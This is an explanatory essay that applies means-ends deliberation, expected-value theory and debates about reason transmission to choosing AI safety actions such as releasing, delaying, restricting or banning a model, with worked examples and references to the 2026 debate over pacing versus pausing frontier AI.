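# Choosing among AI safety actions: means-ends reasoning and expected value

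## Means, ends and expected value

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The worst harm that people in the field discuss is a catastrophe, a loss too large to repair, up to human extinction. People who agree that they must prevent a catastrophe still have to choose among safety actions, which are choices about developing, releasing, restricting, delaying or regulating AI that someone makes at least partly to reduce harm. Philosophers and economists studied this kind of choice long before AI, and two of their accounts apply directly. In means-ends deliberation, an agent starts from an aim and looks for an action that would achieve it. In expected-value theory, an agent scores every available action by all its possible outcomes.

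Take an invented developer that has just finished training a powerful model. Its staff believe that the model could do a great deal of good and could also help a few people do something terrible. They want to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, and they have four options:

- A: release the model now, to anyone, with the safeguards it already has.
- B: give access only to users whom the company has vetted.
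- C: delay the release by six weeks and spend the time improving the safeguards.
- D: never release it.

Someone who shares the company's aim could defend any of these options. A defender of A might argue that wide use exposes faults while they are still small, or that careless rivals will fill the gap if careful companies hold back. A defender of D might reply that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access. B and C look like compromises, but each depends on a guess of its own. B assumes the company is good at picking trustworthy users, and C assumes six weeks of work can make the model much safer.

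### Reasoning from an end

Aristotle gives the classic description of means-ends deliberation in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. "We deliberate not about ends but about means," he wrote. A doctor, for example, takes healing as his end and asks how to achieve it. If several means would do, he looks for the one by which the end is "most easily and best produced". If only one would do, he asks how to bring it about, and works backward until he reaches something he can do himself. If a step proves impossible, he gives up the search.

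The developer's staff could reason this way. A catastrophe would be less likely if fewer people could get dangerous help from the model. Fewer could if the safeguards held up against determined users, and the safeguards would hold up better if engineers had time to attack and repair them. The engineers would have that time if the company delayed the release, which it can do today. This reasoning leads to option C, but reasoning about the users' character would lead just as readily to option B, and reasoning about access to the model would lead to option D. Aristotle's test for choosing among means is which achieves the end "most easily and best", but he gave no way to measure this. He observed that any sensible man in a storm throws cargo overboard to save himself and the crew, though no one would do it for its own sake. But he admitted that it is sometimes hard to determine "what should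 be chosen at what cost".

Later philosophers describe this activity more broadly. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes agents who reason about what to do as weighing the considerations for and against the actions open to them. Those considerations can include the value of the cargo and doubts about the end itself. A company may take its safety aim for granted while it plans a release and question that aim at another time.

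### Means, side effects and baselines

An end is what an agent is trying to bring about, such as a lower chance of an AI catastrophe. A means is an action that would bring about the end or help to do so, and an action with only some chance of helping still counts. Philosophers interpret "help" broadly. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), flicking a switch causes a room to light up, playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have kept someone from completing the school year. Most safety actions resemble the vaccination. When they work, they prevent something from going wrong, so it is often hard to tell afterwards whether they did anything.

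A means is necessary if the agent cannot reach the end without it, and sufficient if it is enough to secure the end. It is helpful if it is neither but still improves the chances. If the developer wants to release the model only after outside experts have tested its safeguards, waiting for the experts to finish is a necessary means. Option D is sufficient for the narrow end of ensuring that the public never gets the model from the company. It is not sufficient for preventing an AI catastrophe, since thieves might copy the model, the company's staff might misuse it, and other developers will keep training theirs. For that larger end, B, C and D are each at most helpful.

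Actions also have side effects, which are consequences, good or bad, that nobody chose the action to produce. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth must also intend to use her instruments. She expects to hurt the patient, but she need not intend the pain, because she can pull the tooth without intending to cause any. The patient still feels the pain, so calling it a side effect is no reason to ignore it. The side effects of a six-week delay include lost income and a longer wait for people the model would have helped. Engineers might also find a fault they were not looking for, which would be a good side effect.

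To know what an action achieves, an agent has to compare it with the baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did not take the action. The encyclopedia's entry illustrates this with a medical case. A doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve his pain. If she adds Drug 2, it will first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it into a third drug, which will also relieve the pain. Drug 2 would be part of the cause of the relief, but the patient would be no better off for it, so the doctor would seem to have no reason to give it, even if it were cheap. Similarly, if a regulator was certain to ban a model, a developer that withholds it helps to prevent its release but doesn't change the outcome. A developer's restraint may also change little if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, because the harm will happen anyway.

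Expected value is harder to compare across actions when rivals are involved, because they react to the action chosen. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a thought experiment in which Chinese laboratories gain about six months of progress by learning from American models. If American laboratories then held their models back for an extra six months, the Chinese ones would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two might not change much. The figures are hypothetical, but the case still illustrates the risk of assuming that a rival will continue at its present speed whatever one does.

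### Coherence and reasons

An agent is instrumentally incoherent if it intends an end, believes that it will reach the end only if it intends a certain means, and refuses to intend that means. For example, Way writes in *Instrumental Rationality* that it would be irrational for someone who decides to give up smoking to take no steps towards doing so.

The standard applies to intentions, and much less clearly to wishes. Way argues that it is not irrational to want both to finish a paper tonight and to see the last showing of a film, though it would be irrational to intend both. The developer can likewise want safety, income and a lead over its rivals, but it cannot coherently intend to release the model on Friday and to complete beforehand repairs that it believes will take six weeks.

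It is easy to overestimate how often a charge of incoherence is justified. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly is coherent if she plans to go by sea. A new doctoral student who does not yet intend to submit the final paperwork may also be coherent, since she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded that opportunities for instrumental incoherence may be very rare. So a critic who accuses the developer of hypocrisy for choosing B over C has to show that the developer itself believes C is necessary, which it probably doesn't. Even an agent that really is incoherent can become coherent by adopting the means, changing its mind about whether the means is necessary, or abandoning the end, as a company would if it dropped its safety aim altogether.

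An agent can be coherent without having good reason to act as it does. The encyclopedia's entry illustrates this with a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. He intends to start it, and he knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for doing so. If he forms that second intention, his attitudes are perfectly coherent, but philosophers disagree about whether he ought to form it. On a desire-based theory, what an agent ought to do depends on what would satisfy the agent's strongest desires, so the madman ought to intend to press the button. On a value-based theory, it depends on what is worth achieving, whether or not the agent wants it, so presumably he ought not to. Most readers will agree with the value-based verdict, and anyone who thinks a developer ought to care about catastrophe even if the developer doesn't is relying on something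 like a value-based theory.

Someone with a good end can have coherent intentions and still have no reason to act on them. In another of the entry's cases, a woman wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with what she takes to be gin, but the bottle contains petrol. Her intention fits her beliefs, but on a theory that goes by her actual circumstances she has no reason to drink the mixture. Few AI developers resemble the madman, but many could make the woman's mistake, for example by delaying a model for six weeks to install a filter that does not work. One might object that an agent can act only on the evidence it has, and some philosophers do tie reasons to evidence instead of facts. On their view, the developer had a reason to install the filter only if the evidence supported it, so the company's confidence would still not be enough. A further question is transmission, that is, whether and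 how strongly reasons for an end pass to the means that serve it.

### Expected value

An agent who uses expected-value theory begins with the options and not with an end. For each option the agent lists the possible outcomes, gives each a value and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the results:

$$EV(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,V(o)$$

Here $A$ is an action, $o$ ranges over its possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $V(o)$ is the value of that outcome. The rule is to choose the action with the highest total. Decision theorists usually write "utility" instead of "value".

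The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. She would most like to stay dry without carrying the umbrella, then to stay dry while carrying it, and would least like to get wet.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
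| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take the umbrella. With these values, she should leave it behind only if the chance of rain were below one half. But suppose she minds getting wet less, so that being wet is worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and staying dry without it 8. Taking the umbrella then scores 4, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Her order of preference is the same, but she should now leave the umbrella behind. The developer therefore has to say how much worse a catastrophe would be than a costly delay, and not just that it would be worse, which everybody accepts.

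The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays to explain how to measure the distances between options on a person's scale of preference. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on her scale, we find the chance of Cardiff that makes her indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, so the developer can set the value of its baseline at zero and count every option as a gain or a loss from there without changing the ranking.

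Expected-value theory and means-ends reasoning agree when an agent cares about only one end. If success has value 1 and failure has value 0, the expected value of an action is the probability that it achieves the end, so the best action is the means most likely to work. The two methods differ once the agent cares about anything else. Way imagines a traveller for whom flying is the best way to get from London to Paris, but who may still do well to take a slower route if it lets her visit friends. Expected-value theory includes the visit, the fare and the risk of missing a connection in the value of an outcome, so reaching Paris is one consideration among several. Preventing a catastrophe is treated the same way, through the negative value assigned to the catastrophe and its probability under each option.

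Many theorists think careful means-ends reasoning is the same as maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded values, goods that can't be measured on a common scale, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. A possible AI catastrophe raises all four. People don't agree on what value to assign to the end of humanity, and no estimate of its probability has been well tested.

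The formula does not rule out the madman's choice, either. Orthodox decision theory is a minimal account of rationality that does not address which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable. If the values record what the madman prefers, pressing the button has the highest expected value. The philosopher John Broome takes the values to measure what is objectively better, and on that reading pressing the button presumably ranks last. Anyone who applies the formula to a safety action therefore needs to specify whose good the values measure. Measuring the good of the developer's shareholders, its customers or the rest of humanity could give three different rankings of A to D.

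Does having a good end determine which means an agent should take? If not, is expected value the right way to choose among them?

In late 2026 these have become practical questions, because people who fear the same outcome are choosing different means. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them, so how to build AI matters as well as whether to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of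 its next one by six weeks, which Amodei admitted had a cost. This is close to option C. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI had already halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. That is nearer to option D, though a halt is not a promise never to release the model.

Critics who want the risk just as low reject the slower pace as a means. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers international coordination a likely necessity, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,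 compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says that slowing down does not avert the danger and that the driver has to stop. Amodei answers such proposals by calling stopping "infeasible and undesirable", which are separate objections. If stopping is infeasible, it is not an available means, and Aristotle's deliberator would drop it and look for another. If it is feasible but undesirable, the dispute is about whether its harms outweigh its benefits. Häggström's analogy answers neither objection, because it concerns only whether slowing down is enough.

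## Testing whether an end supports a means

Amodei and Häggström both want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they describe their aims differently. Häggström's driver wants to avert the danger altogether, while Amodei wants to avoid recklessness and still get the benefits of AI. Before people can judge whether a pause or a ban is a good means, they have to state its goal precisely enough that they could later tell whether they had achieved it.

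### Stating the end

The invented developer's staff might state their aim as "prevent catastrophe", "reduce the probability of catastrophe" or "obtain the benefits of AI at acceptable risk". These aims favour different options, even though they are easy to mistake for one another.

If the aim is to prevent catastrophe, option D, never releasing the model, looks best. Any release leaves some chance that a user will get dangerous help from the model, and D removes that chance. Lost income and lost medical benefits don't count against D, because they aren't part of the aim. But the company can't achieve this aim if it is taken literally, because even D isn't sufficient to prevent catastrophe.

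If the aim is to reduce the probability, the staff have to compare each option with the baseline. Suppose the engineers would spend the six weeks inventing safeguards that also work on other companies' models, and rivals would copy them after the release. Option C would then lower the risk from the whole industry, while D would lower only the risk from one model, so C would be the better choice. But any reduction, however small, satisfies the aim as worded. Even option A would qualify if the company added one more filter on the morning of the release. The staff need to say how large a reduction they want and over what period.

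If the aim is to obtain the benefits at acceptable risk, D fails because it obtains none of the benefits. If hospitals and universities would produce most of the model's benefits, option B would deliver most of them immediately, and the staff could choose it as long as the remaining risk was below their limit. If the existing safeguards already keep the risk below that limit, A is better still. The choice therefore depends on where the limit is, and a developer that sets its own limit after seeing its test results can make almost any option acceptable.

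It is also hard to tell whether anyone has achieved these aims. A catastrophe would show that prevention had failed, but years without one are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the probability of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. At 5 percent a year, it is still about 0.60, so ten such years are only about one and a half times as likely at the lower risk. The staff need a nearer aim that they can check, such as "by 1 December, outside testers who spend 500 hours attacking the safeguards get no usable help with a weapon". This aim is itself only a means to a lower chance of catastrophe, and the model could pass the test and still be dangerous.

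### From "ought" to "ought"

Once the staff have an end worth pursuing, it seems that they ought to take the means to it. *Transmission Failures* (White, 2016) begins with an everyday case. You ought to see your doctor today, and you can't do so without taking the day off work, so you ought to take the day off. The developer could reason the same way. It ought to release only a model that outsiders have tested, and it can't do that without waiting for the testers to finish, so it ought to wait.

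Both conclusions seem right, but the general principle behind them has several versions. They differ in whether the means is necessary or sufficient, and in how much passes from the end to the means. An agent can have a reason to do something and still not be someone who ought to do it, because other reasons may outweigh that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six simple versions, in which E is the end and M the means:

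| If you... | and M is necessary for E | and M is sufficient for E |
|---|---|---|
| ought to do E | you ought to do M (Ought Necessity) | you ought to do M (Ought Sufficiency) |
| have a reason to do E | that is as strong a reason to do M (Strong Reasons Necessity) | that is as strong a reason to do M (Strong Reasons Sufficiency) |
| have a reason to do E | that is some reason to do M (Weak Reasons Necessity) | that is some reason to do M (Weak Reasons Sufficiency) |

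Philosophers test these principles by looking for cases in which the end is worth pursuing and M is a means to it, but the conclusion about M is wrong. They have found four kinds of failure, all of which can occur with safety actions.

### Costly and objectionable means

Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska. He could fly there or accept free passage on a merchant ship, but the flight costs more than he would earn. Flying is sufficient for getting to the job, but he ought not to fly, so Ought Sufficiency is false. The example doesn't refute the principles about reasons, because we can say he has a reason to fly that is outweighed by the fare. It doesn't refute Ought Necessity either, because he doesn't need to fly.

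An AI developer could make the mistake that this case exposes. If it ought to keep its new model away from terrorists this winter, shutting down every data centre it owns would achieve that. But the shutdown would also cut off the hospitals that use its older models, and simply not releasing the new one would work as well. The fact that the shutdown would stop the misuse therefore doesn't settle whether the company should do it.

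Some means are so objectionable that it seems wrong to say there is any reason to take them. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, someone has a reason to relieve his hunger. Eating a sandwich would be sufficient, and so would killing himself. If he has no reason to kill himself, even Weak Reasons Sufficiency is false. Joseph Raz and Mark Schroeder have replied that he does have such a reason, but other reasons outweigh it so heavily that nobody would bother to mention it, which is why it sounds odd to say so. Kiesewetter and Gertken are not persuaded. In *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, they reject the "liberal" principle that an agent has a reason to take any means to what it has reason to do, and they defend a narrower one.

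Necessary means can be just as objectionable. In one example, a college can change its policy only by unanimous vote, and an old don votes against every change. Killing him is therefore a necessary means to improving the policy. Anyone who denies that there is any reason to kill him has to give up both Strong and Weak Reasons Necessity. They can keep Ought Necessity, because the need for a murder is a strong reason against improving the policy. If that reason is decisive, no one ought to improve the policy, so the principle doesn't imply that anyone ought to kill him.

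An international AI treaty could run into the same difficulty if it needed every country's consent and one delegate would never give it. A government that could get the treaty only by having him killed should reconsider whether it ought to get the treaty, rather than conclude that it ought to kill him. Reconsidering the end is easy in the college example, where the policy obviously isn't worth a life, but harder when the end is preventing human extinction, because people disagree about how much harm that end could justify and about whether some acts are forbidden whatever they would prevent.

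### Means that undermine the end

Ryan Millsap gives the example of Kenny, a baker who has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Kenny can't put on the display without baking a loaf, so he has reason to bake one. Baking a giant loaf is a sufficient means to baking a loaf, so by a second plausible step he has reason to bake a giant loaf. But the giant loaf would use all the flour, leaving none for the cake, and ruin the display.

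The reasoning fails at the step to a sufficient means. If the loaf is necessary for the display and flour is necessary for the loaf, then flour is necessary for the display too, and nothing necessary for an achievable end can rule that end out. But the giant loaf is only one way to bake a loaf, and it leaves no room for the cake. The case is therefore a reason not to add a sufficiency principle to the necessity principles, but it is no reason to reject the necessity principles.

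Another of Millsap's arguments shows that we can't accept both kinds of principle without some restriction. Suppose the developer has reason to test its model. It can't do so without making the statement "we test the model or we publish its weights" true (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). So, by Weak Reasons Necessity, it has reason to make the statement true. Publishing the weights would be sufficient to make it true, so, by Weak Reasons Sufficiency, the developer has reason to publish them. The same steps would produce a reason to do anything at all, and the "ought" versions of the principles would produce an obligation to do anything at all.

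An AI company can easily choose a step that achieves an intermediate goal but defeats the purpose of that goal. Suppose a company wants to be a careful leader in AI because it thinks a careful leader would make catastrophe less likely. To be a careful leader, it has to be a leader, and skipping safety tests might be enough to make it one. But a company that skipped the tests would no longer be careful, so its lead wouldn't serve the original purpose. To avoid this, planners have to check every step against the original end as well as against the step before it.

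### Means that are unlikely to work

Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He ought to review it, and he can't unless he accepts. But if he accepts, he will probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch receives the same invitation and would almost certainly write it. The case comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986). Many readers think that Dispatch has more reason to accept than Procrastinate has. If so, Strong Reasons Necessity is false. If Procrastinate ought to decline, Ought Necessity is false as well. The case doesn't refute Weak Reasons Necessity, because he may still have some reason to accept. It doesn't affect the sufficiency principles either, since a sufficient means is sure to work if the agent takes it.

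Option C could put the developer in Procrastinate's position. Suppose that it ought to spend six weeks repairing its safeguards before the release. Suppose also that once the delay begins, its managers will move the engineers to the next model and eventually release this one unrepaired. The best course is to delay and make the repairs. The second best is option B, giving access to vetted users now. The worst is to delay without making the repairs, because customers wait and the developer loses income while the safeguards stay as they were. Should the developer delay?

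Whether the company should delay depends on a dispute that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes as being about whether an agent's obligations depend on how it would freely act. Actualists think they can, so they would tell the company not to delay, because it would waste the extra time. Possibilists think only what the company will be able to do matters, so they would tell it to delay, because it could use the time to make the repairs.

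Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, so they hold that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, since that is the best course open to him. They also hold that he ought to decline, since he wouldn't write it if he accepted. He can't do both, which is awkward because Jackson and Pargetter agree that no ethical theory should make it impossible for people to do everything they ought. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer, which is that Procrastinate can do everything he ought. He ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted, so if he did accept and write it, he would have no obligation to decline. Likewise, a company that delayed and made the repairs would have done nothing wrong.

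Benjamin Kiesewetter thinks this is not enough. His 2015 defence of Ought Necessity focuses on the "ought" that settles what to do after all the reasons have been weighed. People who believe they ought to do something in this sense, but don't intend to do it, are irrational. Now suppose the company's directors correctly believe that they ought to delay and make the repairs, and also that they ought not to delay. They must either form two intentions they know they can't both carry out, or fail to intend something they believe they ought to do. Either way, they would be irrational just because they believed the truth. Kiesewetter concludes that if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, it must be possible to do both. Philosophers call this principle joint satisfiability.

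He also argues from how people ordinarily weigh alternatives. If you have a good reason to go to a Radiohead concert, you have an equally good reason not to go to a Portishead concert that is on at the same time. So if you have most reason to see your doctor, you have an equally strong reason not to go to work instead, even if you are going to miss the appointment.

White replies that in these cases the irrationality comes before the conflicting intentions. The directors are already failing to intend the repairs they believe they ought to make, and it is only because of this failure that they ought not to delay. If they firmly intended to make the repairs, it would no longer be true that they ought not to delay, and they would not need to form conflicting intentions. White would therefore weaken joint satisfiability to say that if someone ought to do two things, either they can do both, or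 one obligation holds only because they will not fulfil the other. Procrastinate's obligations satisfy this weaker principle, so he can still be a counterexample to Ought Necessity.

Kiesewetter also has to explain why it seems so wrong to take a day off and waste it. He suggests that you have a further obligation either to keep the appointment or to go to work as usual. White points out that you would have this obligation even if wasting the day did no harm, because you can meet it by seeing your doctor. By the same logic, you have an obligation either to keep the appointment or to put on a tinfoil hat, and nobody thinks the hat matters. So the either-or obligation can't explain what is bad about the wasted day. This seems to be the weakest point in Kiesewetter's defence, since he needs to explain why a useless delay is worse than no delay.

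A regulator doesn't have to settle the dispute, because it can order a delay but can't make the repairs itself. It should therefore predict how the company will use the time. If the company would waste the six weeks, the regulator would do better to order the repairs, or to require the model to pass a test before release. The company's directors, however, control what happens during the delay. If they say "we would only waste the time, so we should release the model to vetted users now", an actualist can agree, but will add that they ought to delay and make the repairs, and that predicting their own failure doesn't excuse it.

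### Superfluous means

In the two-drug case, Drug 2 would help to relieve the pain but leave the patient no better off than Drug 1 alone. Any drawback to giving Drug 2, however small, would outweigh whatever reason the doctor had to give it, which suggests that she never had a reason. The case therefore refutes every sufficiency principle, even the weakest. It doesn't affect the necessity principles, because an agent can't reach the end without a necessary means, so a necessary means can't be superfluous.

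Suppose a filter already blocks every request for help with a certain poison, and the developer considers replacing it with a new filter that would block exactly the same requests. The developer could truthfully announce that the new filter was keeping the recipe from poisoners, but the replacement would make nobody safer. Running the new filter alongside the old one could make people safer, because the old one might fail. Drug 2 is superfluous only because the doctor is certain to give Drug 1 and Drug 1 is certain to work. Few AI safeguards are that reliable, so a critic who calls a safety action superfluous has to show that the end was assured without it.

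### Raz's facilitative principle

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) proposed a principle that avoids most of these problems. The principle is that an agent with an undefeated reason to do something, meaning a reason that no competing reason beats, has a reason to follow any one of the available plans that would facilitate it, but only one. "Facilitate" covers preconditions and helpful steps as well as means in the ordinary sense. Suppose you can see only one of three good films tonight, and you should see A or B rather than C. You have a reason to buy a ticket for A and a reason to buy one for B, but no reason to buy one for C, even though C is worth seeing.

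Raz attaches the reason to whole plans. An agent has reason to take a step only if it has adopted the plan and the plan is still reasonably likely to work. This seems to handle the giant loaf example, since baking that loaf is not a step in any plan that produces both bread and cake. The strength of the reason also depends on the plan's advantages and disadvantages, so the cost of the flight to Alaska counts against flying.

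Plans must also be feasible. If you ought to visit your grandmother on Easter Island today and a strike has grounded every flight, you still have a reason to visit her, but you have no reason to buy a ticket. Raz adds in a footnote that if you are certain not to do something, you have no reason to take steps that would facilitate it, even if you could do it. He would therefore agree with the actualists about Procrastinate if Procrastinate were certain not to write his review.

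Raz thinks these reasons don't depend on what the agent wants. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old child. She still has a reason to feed the child, and so to buy food. A developer that cared nothing about catastrophe would likewise have a reason to pay for safety tests. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome agrees with Raz that an agent can't create a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it, since the end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful". So if a company has a reason to prevent a catastrophe, it is because catastrophes are bad, and the company would have the same reason if its charter didn't mention them.

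B and C may both have a reasonable chance of success. Under Raz's principle, the developer would then have a reason to follow either. To choose between them, the staff would have to decide what chance of success is reasonable and how much each plan's disadvantages weaken the case for it.

### Wide and narrow scope

Critics often argue from an agent's own attitudes instead of from what is worth doing. A critic might tell a regulator: "You intend to prevent a catastrophe, and you admit that only a ban would do it, so you are irrational unless you support a ban." The critic is accusing the regulator of instrumental incoherence. Suppose that the accusation is fair. It still isn't obvious that rationality requires the regulator to support a ban, because there are two ways to understand the requirement to be coherent:

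$$\text{narrow scope:}\quad (I_E \land B) \rightarrow R(I_M)$$

$$\text{wide scope:}\quad R\big((I_E \land B) \rightarrow I_M\big)$$

Here $I_E$ means that the agent intends the end, $B$ that it believes it will achieve the end only if it intends the means, and $I_M$ that it intends the means. $R$ means "rationality requires that". On the narrow reading, an agent that intends the end and has the belief must intend the means. On the wide reading, rationality forbids only the combination of intending the end, having the belief and not intending the means.

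The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* discusses a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend the murder. On the wide reading, he can become coherent by intending the murder, giving up his intention to stay in power, or revising his belief that he must intend the murder to keep power.

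In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give a similar example about the requirement to intend what one believes one ought to do. Ava, an environmental activist, comes to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend to do it. If people always have reason to do what rationality requires, she has acquired a reason to kill everyone just by adopting a crazy belief. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most of them find it unacceptable. On the wide reading, she can satisfy the requirement by dropping the belief instead.

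Like the ruler, the regulator is free to choose what to change. The critic has shown that the regulator must change something, but not that it must support a ban.

On the wide reading, all three ways of becoming coherent satisfy the requirement equally well. Opponents object that the three are not equally rational, which philosophers call the symmetry objection. Suppose the regulator stops believing a ban is necessary only because it doesn't want to impose one. It has become coherent, but by wishful thinking. An agent that gives up its end also seems to have escaped the requirement instead of complying with it.

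Defenders of the wide reading reply that rationality requires more than coherence and also restricts what people may base their attitudes on. One such rule could forbid people from concluding that a step is unnecessary because they are reluctant to take it. The regulator would break that rule if it decided a ban was unnecessary because it disliked bans, but not if it found good evidence that licensing developers would work as well. This reply explains why wishful thinking is irrational without requiring the ruler to intend a murder.

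A harder problem arises if the ruler can't change his end or his belief. He can then become coherent only by intending the murder, so if he ought to be coherent, Ought Necessity implies that he ought to intend it. Michael Bratman answers that people have reason to be coherent only because they have reason to govern themselves, and that they lose this reason when they can't revise their ends. John Brunero objects that someone who doesn't know that he can't revise an end may still deliberate carefully and decide to take the means, which looks like self-government. Rejecting Ought Necessity also avoids the problem, and anyone who thinks Procrastinate should decline has already rejected it. A regulator whose aim is fixed by law has a milder version of the ruler's problem, because it can't drop the aim but can still investigate whether the means is necessary.

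### The argument for a ban

Someone who thinks, like Häggström, that slowing down is not enough might argue as follows:

1. We ought to prevent AI from causing human extinction.
2. Only a global ban on developing more powerful AI would prevent it.
3. So we ought to impose a global ban.

This is an application of Ought Necessity. Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "prevent" means. If it means making extinction impossible, a ban would fail too, because someone might build the system in secret. If it means making extinction less likely, premise 2 is hard to believe, since better safeguards would probably also reduce the risk somewhat. The premise is most plausible when it includes a figure, such as "only a global ban would keep the chance of extinction this century below one in a thousand". Lifland's argument for international coordination is of this kind, because it concerns what would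 make the risk very small. Someone who would accept a risk of one in fifty could agree with him about the facts and still oppose a ban.

Even people who accept premise 2 may not be certain of it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone believes he can arrive on time only by stealing his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do. But he thinks there is a very small chance he could make it by bicycle. Arguably he can still intend to arrive on time, or at least have that as his goal, without being irrational. Likewise, a minister who believes only a ban would work, but gives licensing a 5 percent chance, can pursue safety through licensing without being incoherent. Whether the minister should choose licensing depends on the downsides of a ban and how likely a ban is to work.

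No government can impose a global ban alone, which is a further difficulty for an argument about what "we" should do. A government can propose a treaty, negotiate it and enforce it at home, but other governments may behave like Procrastinate, signing the treaty and then training models in secret. If only the careful countries stopped, the result might be worse than having no treaty. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the ban would hold or that a partial ban would be better than none. Its advocates could support that premise by making inspections part of the treaty from the start.

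Opponents might also compare the ban to killing the old don, and argue that governments ought not to pursue it if enforcing it would take oppressive surveillance or a war. Advocates can fairly reply that human survival matters far more than a college policy, so it would take much greater harm to justify giving up that end. But a ban would only lower the chance of extinction, and how much harm it justifies depends on how much it lowers that chance.

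The argument for a ban is therefore not a proof, but premise 2 may well be true once it contains a figure. If it is true and a ban would hold, governments have a strong reason to seek one. Amodei's warning about leaving AI to authoritarian powers could support a parallel argument for the other side: democracies ought to prevent authoritarian control of AI, only staying ahead would prevent it, so they ought to stay ahead. Anyone who demands evidence for the "only" in the argument for a ban should demand it here too.

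### Walton's critical questions

Since every simple transmission principle faces counterexamples, it makes sense to treat the step from an end to a means as one that an agent can take provisionally. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, who studied the forms of everyday argument, understood practical reasoning in this way. In his scheme, a person has a goal, an action is a means to the goal, and so the person should presumably take the action. The presumption lasts until someone asks a critical question that the person can't answer. The developer could put versions of his questions to option C before choosing it:

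- What other goals might conflict with this one? The company also wants income, and it wants patients to benefit from the model soon. If it cares about those goals, it has to say how much delay they can bear.
- What other actions would serve the goal, and would any of them do it better? The company could give vetted users access while the engineers work, which combines B and C and saves some of the benefits that a full delay would lose.
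- Can the company actually do it? It can certainly postpone the release. Whether it can repair the safeguards in six weeks is less certain, and so is whether its managers will leave the engineers alone for that long.
- What else would happen? Rivals might use the six weeks to catch up, or they might take the chance to slow down too.

The two-drug case suggests also asking whether the company would reach the goal anyway. If a regulator is about to require the same repairs before any release, the company will have to make them whether or not it chooses C today.

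## Estimating the chance that an action works

An action's success probability is the chance that it has the intended effect once someone chooses it. This is hard to judge all at once. An engineer may ask only whether a safeguard would stop an attacker, and a lobbyist only whether a legislature would vote for it. If either is unlikely, the action will probably fail, however likely the other is.

### The success chain

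For a measure to reduce risk, someone has to adopt it, people have to carry it out as designed, and it then has to bring the risk below the baseline. Multiplying the three gives the expected fall in risk:

$$\text{expected fall} = P(\text{adopted}) \times P(\text{carried out} \mid \text{adopted}) \times \text{fall if carried out}$$

The vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a government adviser thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years if nothing changes. She can work on a treaty to halt the training of more powerful models or on a national law that requires safety tests. She makes these estimates:

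| | Chance of adoption | Chance it is carried out as designed | Fall in risk if so | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 10% | 40% | 8 points | 0.32 points |
| Testing law | 60% | 80% | 1 point | 0.48 points |

The treaty would do eight times as much as the law if it worked, but the law has the larger expected effect. Someone who defends the treaty by saying "it would work if everyone did it" may well be right about the 8 points, but is in effect treating adoption and execution as certain. People who dismiss the treaty because "it will never happen" are treating a small chance as zero. If the chance of adoption were 20 percent instead of 10, the treaty's expected effect would be 0.64 points, more than the law's.

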